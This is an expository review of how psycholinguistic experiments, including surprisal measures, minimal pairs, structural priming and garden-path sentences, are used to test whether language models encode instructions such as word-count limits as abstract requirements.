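# Testing How Language Models Represent Instructions with Psycholinguistic Experiments

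## Abstract structure, surface patterns and how experiments tell them apart

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and people direct it with instructions. Psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people understand and produce language, has methods for testing whether a person stores a sentence's structure separately from its words. Researchers have applied these methods to language models for about a decade, mostly to study grammar. More recently, they have begun to ask whether the same methods can show that a model encodes an instruction as an abstract requirement rather than as a familiar string of words, but this question is less settled.

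A constraint is the part of an instruction that limits the output. A limit on length could read "Answer using exactly eight words", or be put as a prohibition, "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", or more awkwardly as "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave such wordings to thirteen models. They kept the task, the target number and the word-counting program fixed, so an answer that satisfies one wording satisfies them all. Five human readers almost always agreed that each wording demanded the exact number, but the models met the limit far more often under some wordings than under others.

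The three instructions share little wording. All contain "eight", "words" and some form of "use", but only one contains "exactly", two are prohibitions, and the number comes fourth in one sentence and last in another. To treat them alike because of their shared meaning, a model would need an internal state that represents "the word count equals eight" and that all three instructions produce. It could instead rely on surface patterns, which are regularities in words, word order, punctuation or parts of speech that predict an answer without the meaning. For example, "exactly", a number and "words" probably often appear together before short texts. A model that had learned only this pattern would do well on the "exactly" wording, but the pattern would not help it with the "Avoid" wording.

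### What a language model computes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The common kind works from left to right, as Jumelet (2024) explains in *Finding Structure in Language Models*: it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. Researchers usually convert these probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context:

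$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets" a model assigns "was" a probability of 1/4 and "were" a probability of 1/32. The surprisals are 2 bits and 5 bits, and the 3-bit gap means that "was" is eight times as probable under the model. Because probabilities multiply along a text, surprisals add, so the surprisal of a whole clause is the sum over its words. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, which is why *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) treated surprisal as a model's counterpart to human reading time.

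Between the input and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds one long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position, and these vectors are its internal states. A model with 32 layers that reads a nine-token instruction therefore produces 288 of them. Each layer adds two updates to the vector it receives, in a scheme that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

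$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. The model then computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer's vector.

In models of this kind, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the model reaches "eight" in "Answer using exactly eight words", no internal state can yet distinguish eight words from eight sentences. In "Avoid using any number of words other than eight", no state before the final token can contain the number. Only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, so it is a natural place to look for an encoded instruction.

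Training also affects how a model treats an instruction. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates. It may well answer one request with another, as if continuing a worksheet. Developers train it further to carry out requests, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes this process for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained the base version on about 6 trillion tokens of text. They then tuned it on example responses, on roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They released a copy after each stage, so *Represented but misread* (2026) could track what each stage of tuning changed in the same base model.

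### Three tests of abstract encoding

Almost any internal state correlates with something, so a definition of representation has to exclude coincidences. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about which inks the printer had in stock. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets.

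For instructions, these conditions suggest a working definition of an abstract encoding as an internal state that stays the same across wordings with the same meaning, differs when the meaning differs, and affects behaviour. This definition gives three tests, for invariance, sensitivity and causal effect.

Invariance rules out a state that merely records the string, and sensitivity rules out one that registers only "something about the number of words". Deleting "or fewer" from the "Do not" wording leaves "Do not use more than eight words", which a six-word answer satisfies. The deletion keeps seven of the nine words but changes the requirement, whereas switching from the "Do not" wording to the "exactly" wording replaces most of the words and keeps the requirement the same. The deletion will therefore change a model's state less than the switch does if its states group these sentences by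 shared words, and more if they group them by requirement.

"The same" has to mean the same in whatever part of the state drives the output, since two different strings will hardly ever produce identical vectors. This is one reason to test for causal effect. The other is that a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal states. But a probe's accuracy shows only that the property can be read there, not that the model uses it, as Jumelet warns. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could easily read from one internal state how decided an agent was about its next action, yet editing that state did not reliably steer what the agent did. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) had already included causality when it tested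 neural networks against a philosophical list of criteria for concepts. The networks met several of the criteria but failed the causal ones.

An encoding can pass these tests for some changes of wording and fail for others. One encoding might pass when "precisely" replaces "exactly" but fail when the number moves to the end of the sentence. Another might pass in both cases but fail when the instruction is phrased as a prohibition. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) therefore deny that there is a sharp line between patterns and abstractions, and place both on one scale, from symbols that often occur together to meaning. Counting falls in the middle of this scale. A fully abstract counter would count any symbol equally well, but *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that how far a model can count depends on what the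 items look like.

Zimmerman and colleagues also tried to rule out the least abstract explanation, that models rely on word co-occurrence. They described invented languages whose rules go against common patterns in ordinary text, gave no sample sentences, and collected 50 outputs per model for each rule. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, which is hard to explain by word co-occurrence. However, we cannot identify a model's internal state from its outputs, and the team leaves the nature of the abstractions open.

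### Encoding, control and execution

Suppose a model reads one of the three wordings and answers in nine words. It may have failed to encode the requirement, or it may have encoded a looser one, such as "about eight". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) allows for the looser encoding because it requires that a genuine representation be able to misrepresent. The model may also have encoded the requirement correctly while something else controlled the output, or the requirement may have controlled the output and the model miscounted.

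Two papers report plausible examples of failures of control. In three cases from *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes robots that kept favouring their original target after the researchers named a different one, even though the new instruction changed the movements predicted within the layers of the robots' software.

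Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced a failure of this type to a single component. He asked five small models how often a word occurred in a list. Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" for a list of ten, although a probe recovered the right number almost perfectly from every layer after the input. A feed-forward block in layer 14 of 16 produced the "8", and switching it off changed the answer. This is good evidence that the block causes the error, but there is weaker evidence that it overwrites a correct count. Each extra word made the prompt one token longer, so a probe could have scored just as well from prompt length alone. The leading candidate just before the block was also 12, not 10.

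The clearest evidence about execution comes from Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*. When they asked for texts of an exact length, from 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the target 1.9% of the time. When they also told it to write a descending number before each word, so that the count appeared in the text, the rate rose to 94.2%. The model had evidently been able to encode the target but had lacked a way to keep count. The longer prompt also spelled out the rules and gave an example, so better encoding may account for part of the gain, and one smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, did not improve at all. Such limits change with each generation of models. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Claude Fable 5 counted lists of up to 317 items with only a few errors, although counting an existing list is easier than keeping count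 while writing.

The nine-word answer looks the same in all of these cases. *Language2Drive* (2026), on driving systems that take spoken-style commands, similarly points out that a model may distinguish two requests perfectly well even if it completes only one of them. Comparing wordings narrows the explanations somewhat. If a model manages eight words under the "exactly" wording but misses under the "Avoid" wording, an inability to count to eight cannot by itself explain the difference, though encoding and control both remain possible explanations.

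Asking the model is not a reliable test either. *LIFEBench* (2025) had models state the length of the texts they had just written, and one of them, GLM-4-9B-Chat, gave the length in the instruction even when its text had a different length. Following an instruction is also ambiguous evidence. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of its output and raised compliance, the share of outputs that satisfy the constraint, from 4% to 90%. But the model got worse at listing its constraints on request, and a probe for them beat guessing from base rates by only 6.4 percentage points, for two ingredients out of five.

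### The logic of minimal contrasts

Psycholinguists face the same difficulty with people, because nobody can directly observe how people represent the structure of a sentence. They vary one property while holding everything else fixed, and infer the representation from the effect of that property.

Futrell and colleagues show how this works with the sentence "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office." Because the sentence opens with "As", a main clause has to follow. If a network keeps track of that, it should find the same clause about the nurse less surprising with "As" at the start than without it. And if the sentence stops at "textbook", the stop should be more surprising with "As" than without. Futrell and colleagues tested 23 sets of such sentences on four networks of types that predate today's models. All four found the main clause less surprising after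 "As", but only two found the early stop more surprising. So a network can learn that "As" makes a second clause likely without learning that it makes one necessary, which neither test alone would have shown.

Holding everything else fixed is harder than it sounds. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out the problem formally. The probability of a string *s* depends on the message *m* behind it and on whether the writer expressed that message grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0):

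$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m,g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two strings reveals something about its grammar only if the strings' messages are about equally probable. GPT-2, an early model, assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth mostly write about one moon. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because the two sentences share a message and differ by a single error. Hu and colleagues tested this account's predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and they held.

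The three wordings of the eight-word limit are far from a minimal pair. They differ in length (five words for "exactly", nine for the others), in the position of the number, and in whether they command or prohibit. A drop in compliance from "exactly" to "Avoid" could come from any of these differences. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore added positive wordings that are longer or that put the number later.

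Even a clean contrast can show only that a model distinguishes two inputs, because different mechanisms may produce the same distinction. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences with the last word missing. The models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92, but Pythia's predictions formed gradually across layers, while GPT-2's changed abruptly at the end.

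### From sentences to instructions

Using these designs on instructions assumes that what works for sentence structure also works for requirements, and there are reasons to doubt that. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal competence, the command of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, the use of language to get things done. The two are separable in people, since some patients with severe aphasia have lost nearly all language but can still play chess or do arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of the time close to human level in formal English but patchy in functional skills. Models have improved a lot since, but the distinction still applies. A model could have the formal competence to parse "more or fewer than eight" and still lack the functional competence to stop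 after the eighth word.

The timing also differs, because researchers can measure a model's grammar at the next word or clause, while a length limit applies until the answer ends. The model can lose track of the limit at any word before then.

Structural priming is the tendency to reuse or expect the sentence structure just encountered, even when the words change. An abstractly encoded requirement has to stay the same when both the words and the structure change. For example, "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" express the same requirement with different structures. A model could represent sentence structure separately from vocabulary and still treat these as two unrelated requests.

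## Structural priming experiments

Psychologists' strongest evidence that people store a sentence's structure apart from its words comes from structural priming. Many of the experiments rely on English speakers being able to choose between two structures with the same meaning, the double-object ("The woman gave the man the book") and the prepositional ("The woman gave the book to the man"). The two sentences differ only in the word "to" and the order of the nouns. If hearing or reading one of them changes how a person then describes an unrelated event, something other than the sentence's meaning has carried over.

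### Priming in people

In Kathryn Bock's 1986 experiments, people repeated a sentence and then described an unrelated picture. They produced more active descriptions after an active sentence, such as "One of the fans punched the referee", than after a passive one. They probably weren't imitating the sentence's structure on purpose, since priming also occurs in patients with poor explicit memory for sentences they have just encountered.

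Martin Pickering and Holly Branigan tested in 1998 how much structural priming depends on the verb. Their participants completed written sentence beginnings, some of which forced a particular structure while others left the choice open. Priming occurred even when the verb changed, but it was stronger when the verb stayed the same, an increase called the lexical boost. This boost might have occurred only because the verb stood right next to the primed structure. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) tested this by reversing the usual order of subject and verb. Repeating the verb still strengthened priming and repeating the subject still did not, which suggests that the boost comes from the word that governs the structure.

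The argument for abstraction depends on priming between sentences that share no words, such as "The woman gave the man the book" and "A chef baked a guest a cake." If encountering one still makes the other more likely, memory for words can't explain it, and whatever carried over must apply to both sentences. Priming also occurs across languages. In 2007 Schoonbaert and colleagues gave Dutch primes to 32 Dutch–English bilinguals, who then produced more prepositional sentences in English after a prepositional prime than after a double-object one. Nonsense primes like "the waitress brunks the book to the monk" have much the same effect as ordinary ones, and an analysis of a sentence can cause priming even after the reader has had to abandon it.

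Researchers are less certain what people have abstracted. In *How broad are thematic roles?*, Ziegler and Snedeker (2018) observe that verbs with similar meanings tend to occur in the same structures. "Give" and "hand" both describe a transfer, and both occur in sentences that name the thing before the recipient. A person who follows "gave the book to the man" with "handed the ball to the dog" may therefore be reusing an order of roles rather than a grammatical structure. Fukumura (2023) still called the source of priming controversial. The dispute matters less for research on instructions than for linguistics, because an order of roles, like a grammatical structure, is independent of particular words.

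Psychologists explain priming in two ways. One is residual activation, in which a structure stays active for a while after use and is therefore easier to retrieve. The other is error-driven learning, in which people constantly predict what comes next and, when a prediction is wrong, adjust their later expectations in proportion to the error. The learning account directly predicts the inverse frequency effect, which is stronger priming by less expected structures. Şafak and Hopp (2025), in *Learning L2 grammar from prediction errors?*, based a test on this prediction, using verbs such as "pay", which usually takes the double-object structure, and "send", which usually takes the prepositional one. Language learners encountered each verb in its less usual structure, where the error should be largest. Both accounts may be right, since Hartsuiker and colleagues found in 2008 that priming persists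 but the lexical boost fades, as one would expect if learning caused the priming and short-lived activation caused the boost.

Priming is less reliable when people read or listen than when they speak or write. *Comparing structural priming between production and comprehension in choice data* (2023) suggests that part of this inconsistency may come from the measurements. Production experiments usually record which structure people choose, while comprehension experiments record how fast they react. Most experiments on language models resemble comprehension experiments, since they present a finished target and compute how expected it was.

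### Measuring priming in a model

Early experiments treated priming as learning. In 2019 Prasad and colleagues gave recurrent networks, a type that predates today's models, further training on a few sentences with one structure. They compared the networks' perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal, before and after. If it fell more for new sentences with the same structure than for sentences with a different one, the networks had generalised the structure. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) credits them with showing that such networks capture features beyond the level of words. But perplexity can fall more for sentences where it starts high, so Prasad and colleagues corrected for this statistically. In *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) found that the assumptions behind this correction did not hold in their own data.

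Sinclair and colleagues therefore kept the target fixed and changed the prime, with no further training. For a target *T* with structure *X*, they compared a prime *P* that has the same structure with one that has the other structure, *Y*:

$$PE(X) = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

This priming effect equals the target's surprisal after the other-structure prime minus its surprisal after the same-structure prime. Both primes contain the same nouns and verb, so their topic cancels out. Suppose that a model gives two targets the following surprisals, which are invented:

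| Target | After "The woman gave the man the book" | After "The woman gave the book to the man" | Priming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A chef baked a guest a cake" | 50 bits | 53 bits | 53 − 50 = 3 bits |
| "A chef baked a cake for a guest" | 48 bits | 49 bits | 48 − 49 = −1 bit |

The double-object target is eight times as probable after the double-object prime as after the prepositional prime, but the prepositional target is half as probable after the prepositional prime as after the double-object prime. Sinclair and colleagues call this pattern biased priming, because the double-object prime makes both targets more likely. They look for positive effects in both structures, and accept a positive effect in one and a near-zero effect in the other as partial evidence.

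A positive effect shows that the difference between the primes affects the model's predictions, but it doesn't identify which internal state carried that difference. The experiments from 2019 to 2024 used models that are small and old by today's standards, so their results are better evidence of what the method can detect than of what current models do.

### Shared words and shared sequences

To keep shared words and related meanings from affecting the comparison, Sinclair and colleagues generated Prime-LM, a corpus of about 1.3 million prime-target pairs. In its core set, a prime and its target share no nouns or verbs, and they avoid nouns and verbs that people readily associate with each other. They also use different articles ("a" in one, "the" in the other), and prepositional pairs use different prepositions ("to" in one, "for" in the other). The set also contains active and passive sentences,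 and a passive prime and its passive target unavoidably share the word "by". Each of the four structures has 1,500 targets, with ten primes per target.

The team tested eleven models from GPT-2, its dialogue version and the similar GPT-Neo. Only the two largest GPT-2 models showed positive effects for all four structures. In one of them, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), the target was more probable after the same-structure prime in 60.5% of active pairs, 81.0% of passive pairs, 65.4% of prepositional pairs and 72.1% of double-object pairs. With no effect, each figure would be about 50%. These majorities are modest, but they show that structure can influence a model's predictions when the prime and target share almost no words.

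In further tests on GPT-2 Large, priming was stronger when the prime and target shared words. A shared verb strengthened it more than shared nouns did, but for active and double-object sentences, shared function words, such as articles and auxiliaries, strengthened it most. Human priming, by contrast, doesn't depend on repeated function words. Similar meaning also strengthened the model's priming, and making only the verb similar helped about as much as making all the nouns similar. When the prime and target were the same sentence, a test of outright copying, the effect ranged from 2.5 for active sentences to 10.1 for double-object ones. No partial overlap of words produced effects that large.

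Priming in GPT-2 Large also depended on meaning more than it does in people. After grammatical but senseless primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effects for passive and double-object sentences shrank, and those for active and prepositional sentences turned negative. The model's representation of structure therefore depended partly on whether the sentence made sense.

The core sentences share a sequence of parts of speech even when they share no words or meaning. "The woman gave the man the book" and "A chef baked a guest a cake" both follow the order article, noun, verb, article, noun, article, noun. A model could learn that such sequences tend to recur without grouping "the man" into a phrase. Sinclair and colleagues therefore expanded one noun phrase in the prime, in the target, or in both, with different expansions, as in "A lady with a red bag chased a minister".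 If the model tracks phrases, the extra words shouldn't matter. The priming effect stayed positive in every condition but shrank in several, so matching sequences probably account for part of the original result. The remaining effect is better evidence that the model tracks phrases, although a sentence with one expanded phrase still shares most of its sequence with the other sentence.

Two more experiments varied the prime's distance from the target and the number of primes. Priming weakened, particularly for double-object and prepositional sentences, when the team moved the prime further from the target and kept the total context length constant. Priming grew steadily as the number of same-structure primes rose from one to five. This second result is harder to interpret because the team compared each series with a single prime of the other structure. A run of short, similarly built sentences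 may make any sentence of that kind more expected, and only a comparison with an equally long series of the other structure could rule this out.

### A preference for one structure

In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) ran the double-object and prepositional part of Prime-LM on GPT-2 Large and on newer models with about 7 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned. They expected to understand the imbalance between the two structures better, but found that it had grown. On the core pairs, the effects for the two structures were negatively correlated (−0.72 to −0.77), and only 26% to 38% of the items showed positive effects for both. The models favoured double-object targets. In people, both effects are usually positive and the prepositional one tends to be larger.

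Some of this imbalance comes from the measure itself. Both invented targets begin "A chef baked a", which has no structure yet for the prime to match. If these four words are more probable after one prime than after the other, the difference raises one effect and lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose the words account for 20 bits after the double-object prime and 22 bits after the prepositional one. This adds 2 bits to the double-object effect and subtracts 2 bits from the prepositional effect. Over the remaining words alone, both effects are positive, at 1 bit each.

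Jumelet and colleagues made this correction by counting only from the noun where the two targets diverge. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, the correlation weakened from −0.76 to −0.52, so the shared opening explained much, but not all, of the imbalance.

Scoring each word separately also showed where repetition strengthens priming. Repeated nouns strengthened it only at the repeated nouns, which looks like copying rather than structural priming. A repeated verb also strengthened it at the following nouns, even though those nouns were new. For instance, after "gave the man the book", a model given "gave" again seems to predict a recipient before a thing. This is better evidence of structural priming, although the structure may be tied to that verb. In the core pairs, which shared no words, consistent priming of both structures appeared only late in the target, at the "a" of "guest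 a cake" or the "for" of "cake for a guest".

### Unexpected primes

Jumelet and colleagues next ran a regression on 30,000 items to find what predicts the strength of priming. Words shared by the prime and target were the best predictors. Shared prepositions were among the strongest, contrary to what Bock found in people in 1989. The models also showed the inverse frequency effect. Primes with higher surprisal had more influence, and a verb that usually takes the prepositional structure primed double-object targets more strongly when it appeared in a double-object sentence. Most of the verbs lean towards the prepositional structure in these models, which makes most double-object primes unexpected and may explain why double-object targets gain more. The regression accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, which leaves much of what determines priming unknown.

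Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used the inverse frequency effect to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Some researchers hold that this process is equivalent to gradient descent, the error-driven procedure that sets a network's weights during training. If so, an improbable example should change the model's predictions more than a probable one does. Zhou and colleagues treated the prime as an example and found this effect, which was stronger in larger models. They concluded that in-context learning is error-driven.

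Both results count against plain copying, which would not depend on how unexpected a structure was. They are weaker evidence about learning because, as Jumelet and colleagues point out, the inverse frequency effect in people leaves patterns in the texts they write. A model trained on those texts could reproduce the patterns without computing any error as it reads. Jumelet and colleagues propose repeating the test on models whose training data researchers control, so that they know how often each structure occurs.

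### Priming across languages

A change of language between prime and target removes most shared words at once. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, took the sentences from eight bilingual experiments on people, covering English, Dutch, Spanish, German, Greek and Polish. They ran them on seven multilingual models, five from the XGLM family and two from the PolyLM family. Their measure is the probability of one target as a share of both. For the prepositional (PO) and double-object (DO) structures, it is

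$$P_N(\text{PO} \mid \text{prime}) = \frac{P(T_{\text{PO}} \mid \text{prime})}{P(T_{\text{PO}} \mid \text{prime}) + P(T_{\text{DO}} \mid \text{prime})}$$

In the invented example, the prepositional target's share is 94% after the prepositional prime and 80% after the double-object prime. This measure shows priming where the log-probability measure gave a mixed result, because it cancels any boost that a prime gives to both targets. It also removes the preference for one structure as a confound, but it can't show whether priming affects both structures or only one.

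| Prime and target | Structures | Models with a significant effect (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, then English | double-object or prepositional | 6 |
| English, then Dutch | double-object or prepositional | 7 |
| Dutch, then English | "the boy's scarf" or "the scarf of the boy" | 7 |
| Spanish, then English | active or passive | 4 |
| German, then English | double-object or prepositional | 1 |
| English, then German | double-object or prepositional | 2 |
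| Greek, then English | active or passive | 5 |
| Polish, then English | active or passive | 4 |

Significant effects appeared in 36 of the 56 combinations of model and experiment, always in the direction found in people. The results for German were weak, but the two German experiments had only 32 primes each and found small effects in people as well. Six of the eight experiments had English targets, so Michaelov and colleagues also reversed the order of the languages in four of them. English primes reliably affected Dutch and Spanish targets, but only one model showed a significant effect on Polish targets and only two on Greek targets.

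Some models had no training data in some of the languages, so they serve as controls. The PolyLM models had not trained on Greek, and Greek primes did not affect their English targets, as expected if the effect requires some knowledge of Greek. But four of the five XGLM models had not trained on Polish or Dutch, and three of those four still showed significant priming from Polish to English. Dutch primes affected nearly all four. The one XGLM model that had trained on Polish did not show significant priming from Polish to English. Stray Polish and Dutch sentences in the training text could explain the priming from languages the models had not trained on, as could cues that require little grammar, such as the resemblance between many Dutch and English words.

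Michaelov and colleagues also ran four single-language experiments, one in Dutch, one in Greek and two in Mandarin. Every model showed significant priming in all four, including the PolyLM models, which had shown no priming from Greek to English. Unless these models had learned some Greek by accident, they probably responded to repeated words and word endings in the Greek experiment. Priming within one language can apparently arise without the grammatical knowledge it is supposed to reveal, so the crosslingual results are more valuable.

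Changing the language between prime and target removes most shared content and function words, and so most chances to copy, but other confounds remain. A Dutch prepositional prime and an English prepositional target both name the thing before the recipient, so they share an order of roles. They also have similar sequences of parts of speech, with a preposition in the same place. If a multilingual model has similar internal states for "to" and its Dutch counterpart, the two sentences in effect share a function word too. More distant languages allow a stricter test. In *Modeling Bilingual Sentence Processing*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used Chinese and English to compare recurrent networks with Transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's models. According to *Towards Human Cognition*, the Transformers reproduced crosslingual priming better.

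### Priming in generated text

All of these experiments scored targets that researchers had written. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had the models write the target, as Bock's participants had done. They gave each model a prime followed by the start of a new sentence, such as "The student sent the", sampled a continuation of up to 40 tokens and kept the first sentence. A trained classifier then labelled it as double-object, prepositional or neither. To avoid any influence of instruction tuning, they used only base models, seven in total, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested only this one English construction. In principle, the prime in this design could also be an instruction.

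A model may write prepositional sentences after a prepositional prime because it often writes them anyway, so Pucci and colleagues used three baselines: no prime, a prime with neither structure (such as "Roger is lucky.") and a prime with the other structure. The table gives the average rates across the seven models when the prime and the sentence beginning shared no words and had little similarity in meaning.

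| Sentence written | No prime | Prime with neither structure | Prime with the other structure | Prime with the same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional | 9.1% | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Double-object | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 9.0% |

All seven models produced each structure more often after a matching prime than in any baseline. Compared with the strictest baseline, a prime with the other structure, a matching prime raised the rate by about 7 percentage points for prepositional sentences and 5 for double-object ones. Much of the increase over no prime must come from what the two structures share, perhaps the idea of a transfer, because even a double-object prime more than doubled the rate of prepositional sentences.

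By these averages, 78% of the sentences that used one of the two structures were prepositional when there was no prime, compared with 86% after a prepositional prime and 69% after a double-object prime. The primes thus shifted the models' choice by about the same amount in each direction, but the models still wrote mostly prepositional sentences.

The evidence for an inverse frequency effect depends on whether the increases are measured in relative terms or in percentage points. Compared with the other-structure baseline, the rate of double-object sentences roughly doubled, while the rate of prepositional sentences rose by a little over a third. Pucci and colleagues consider this consistent with the effect. But a large relative increase is easier to reach from a low starting rate, and the more common prepositional structure gained more percentage points.

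Researchers also lose control over the words when a model writes its own target, because the model can copy words from the prime. In Prime-LM, they could ensure that the target and prime shared no words. In one example, the prime "The princess gave a book to the man" came before "The student sent a", and the model continued with "book to the teacher". A model that only reused the first noun after the verb would also write "book" here, and would write "man" if the prime had been "The princess gave the man a book". Either noun would make the rest of the sentence more likely to follow the prime's structure, even if the model had no abstract representation of that structure.

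The data fit this possibility but don't establish it. Sentences that matched the prime's structure also shared more words with the prime than other sentences did. Some of that overlap is automatic because a second prepositional sentence will often repeat "to". Pucci and colleagues conclude that priming of structure and repetition of words tend to occur together, but leave open which one strengthens the other.

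Their test of meaning is open to a similar doubt. They linked the two sentences by making the last person in the prime the subject of the new sentence, so "gave a toy to a man" was followed by "The man sent the". This raised the rate of matching double-object sentences by 10 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and the rate of matching prepositional sentences by 2 to 9 points. The link makes the text more coherent, but it also repeats a noun, and the team acknowledges that a lexical boost could be responsible.

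The team compared each sentence's length with the prime's to test whether it repeated the prime's sequence of parts of speech. Among sentences that matched the prime's structure, 63% of double-object sentences and 74% of prepositional sentences differed from the prime in length, and most of these were longer. But a longer sentence can repeat the whole sequence and then add a phrase, so this check is weaker than the one in Prime-LM, which uses expanded noun phrases.

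The classifier also adds some uncertainty. On hand-labelled sentences from three of the models, it recognised only 58% to 65% of the double-object sentences. When the team repeated the analysis on 2,700 hand-labelled sentences, structural priming between sentences unrelated in meaning had the same direction as before but was statistically reliable in only one comparison, for prepositional sentences from Phi-2. The smaller sample probably explains much of the difference. The evidence for priming in generated text depends mainly on the automatic labels.

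Pucci and colleagues had no human responses to the same sentences. *Structural priming in humans and large language models*, which Sinclair and four colleagues published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026, compares people and models directly. According to Pucci and colleagues, it found that models predicted human priming less well when prime and target shared function words, and that the direction of the effect could differ substantially between people and models on individual items. The finding on function words agrees with the earlier results from GPT-2 Large and the 7-billion-parameter models. It also makes function words an obvious confound for experiments on instructions, where small words such as "exactly", "not" and "than" express much of the requirement.

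## Garden-path sentences and corrected statements

The primes in the experiments so far kept one structure from start to finish. A garden-path sentence leads readers to a first analysis that a later word rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted. But "ran" needs a subject, and "the deer" is the only candidate, so the sentence doesn't specify what the man hunted. A comma after "hunted" prevents the misreading without changing any words, so researchers often use the comma version as a control.

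If the first analysis still affects behaviour after "ran", some trace of it must have survived the correction. This matters for instructions because people revise them. If someone asks for exactly eight words and then changes the number to twelve, both numbers remain in the model's input.

### Lingering misreadings in people

In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) had students read such sentences and then answer questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" The grammar supports only "no", but a reader might guess "yes" because the sentence mentions a hunter and a deer. The control sentences allowed the same guess but gave the verb another object, as in "While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods." Students who read at their own pace wrongly answered "yes" after 36.1% of the garden-path sentences and 13.5%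 of the controls.

Delaying the correction made the misreading more persistent. When "the deer" was lengthened to "the deer that was brown and graceful", wrong answers rose from 28.6% to 43.7%, compared with a rise from 10.7% to 16.3% in the controls. Wrong answers were rarer when the misreading was less plausible, as when the deer "paced in the zoo". The students rated their confidence in the wrong answers at about 3.2 out of 4, so they were not simply guessing.

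Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often repair a sentence only as far as they need to. Later experiments confirmed that misreadings linger, but researchers disagree about the cause (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013, *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*).

Asking people about the deer makes them think back to the sentence, which could itself revive the misreading. Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues avoided this by using priming (*The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, 2006). Their participants read a garden-path sentence and then completed an unrelated beginning such as "While the nurse washed". In the first experiment, 33.6% of the completions gave the verb an object, compared with 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma. The difference is small, but it suggests that the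 abandoned misreading stayed active.

### Why models underestimate the difficulty

Most research on garden paths in language models measures surprisal at the word that rules out the first analysis. Surprisal is higher where people slow down, but it greatly underestimates how much they slow down. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified calculation for sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", in which "fed" turns out to mean "who was fed". GPT-2's surprisal over the three critical words is about 4 bits higher than in the unambiguous version. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit adds roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time, so GPT-2 predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, but people slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds.

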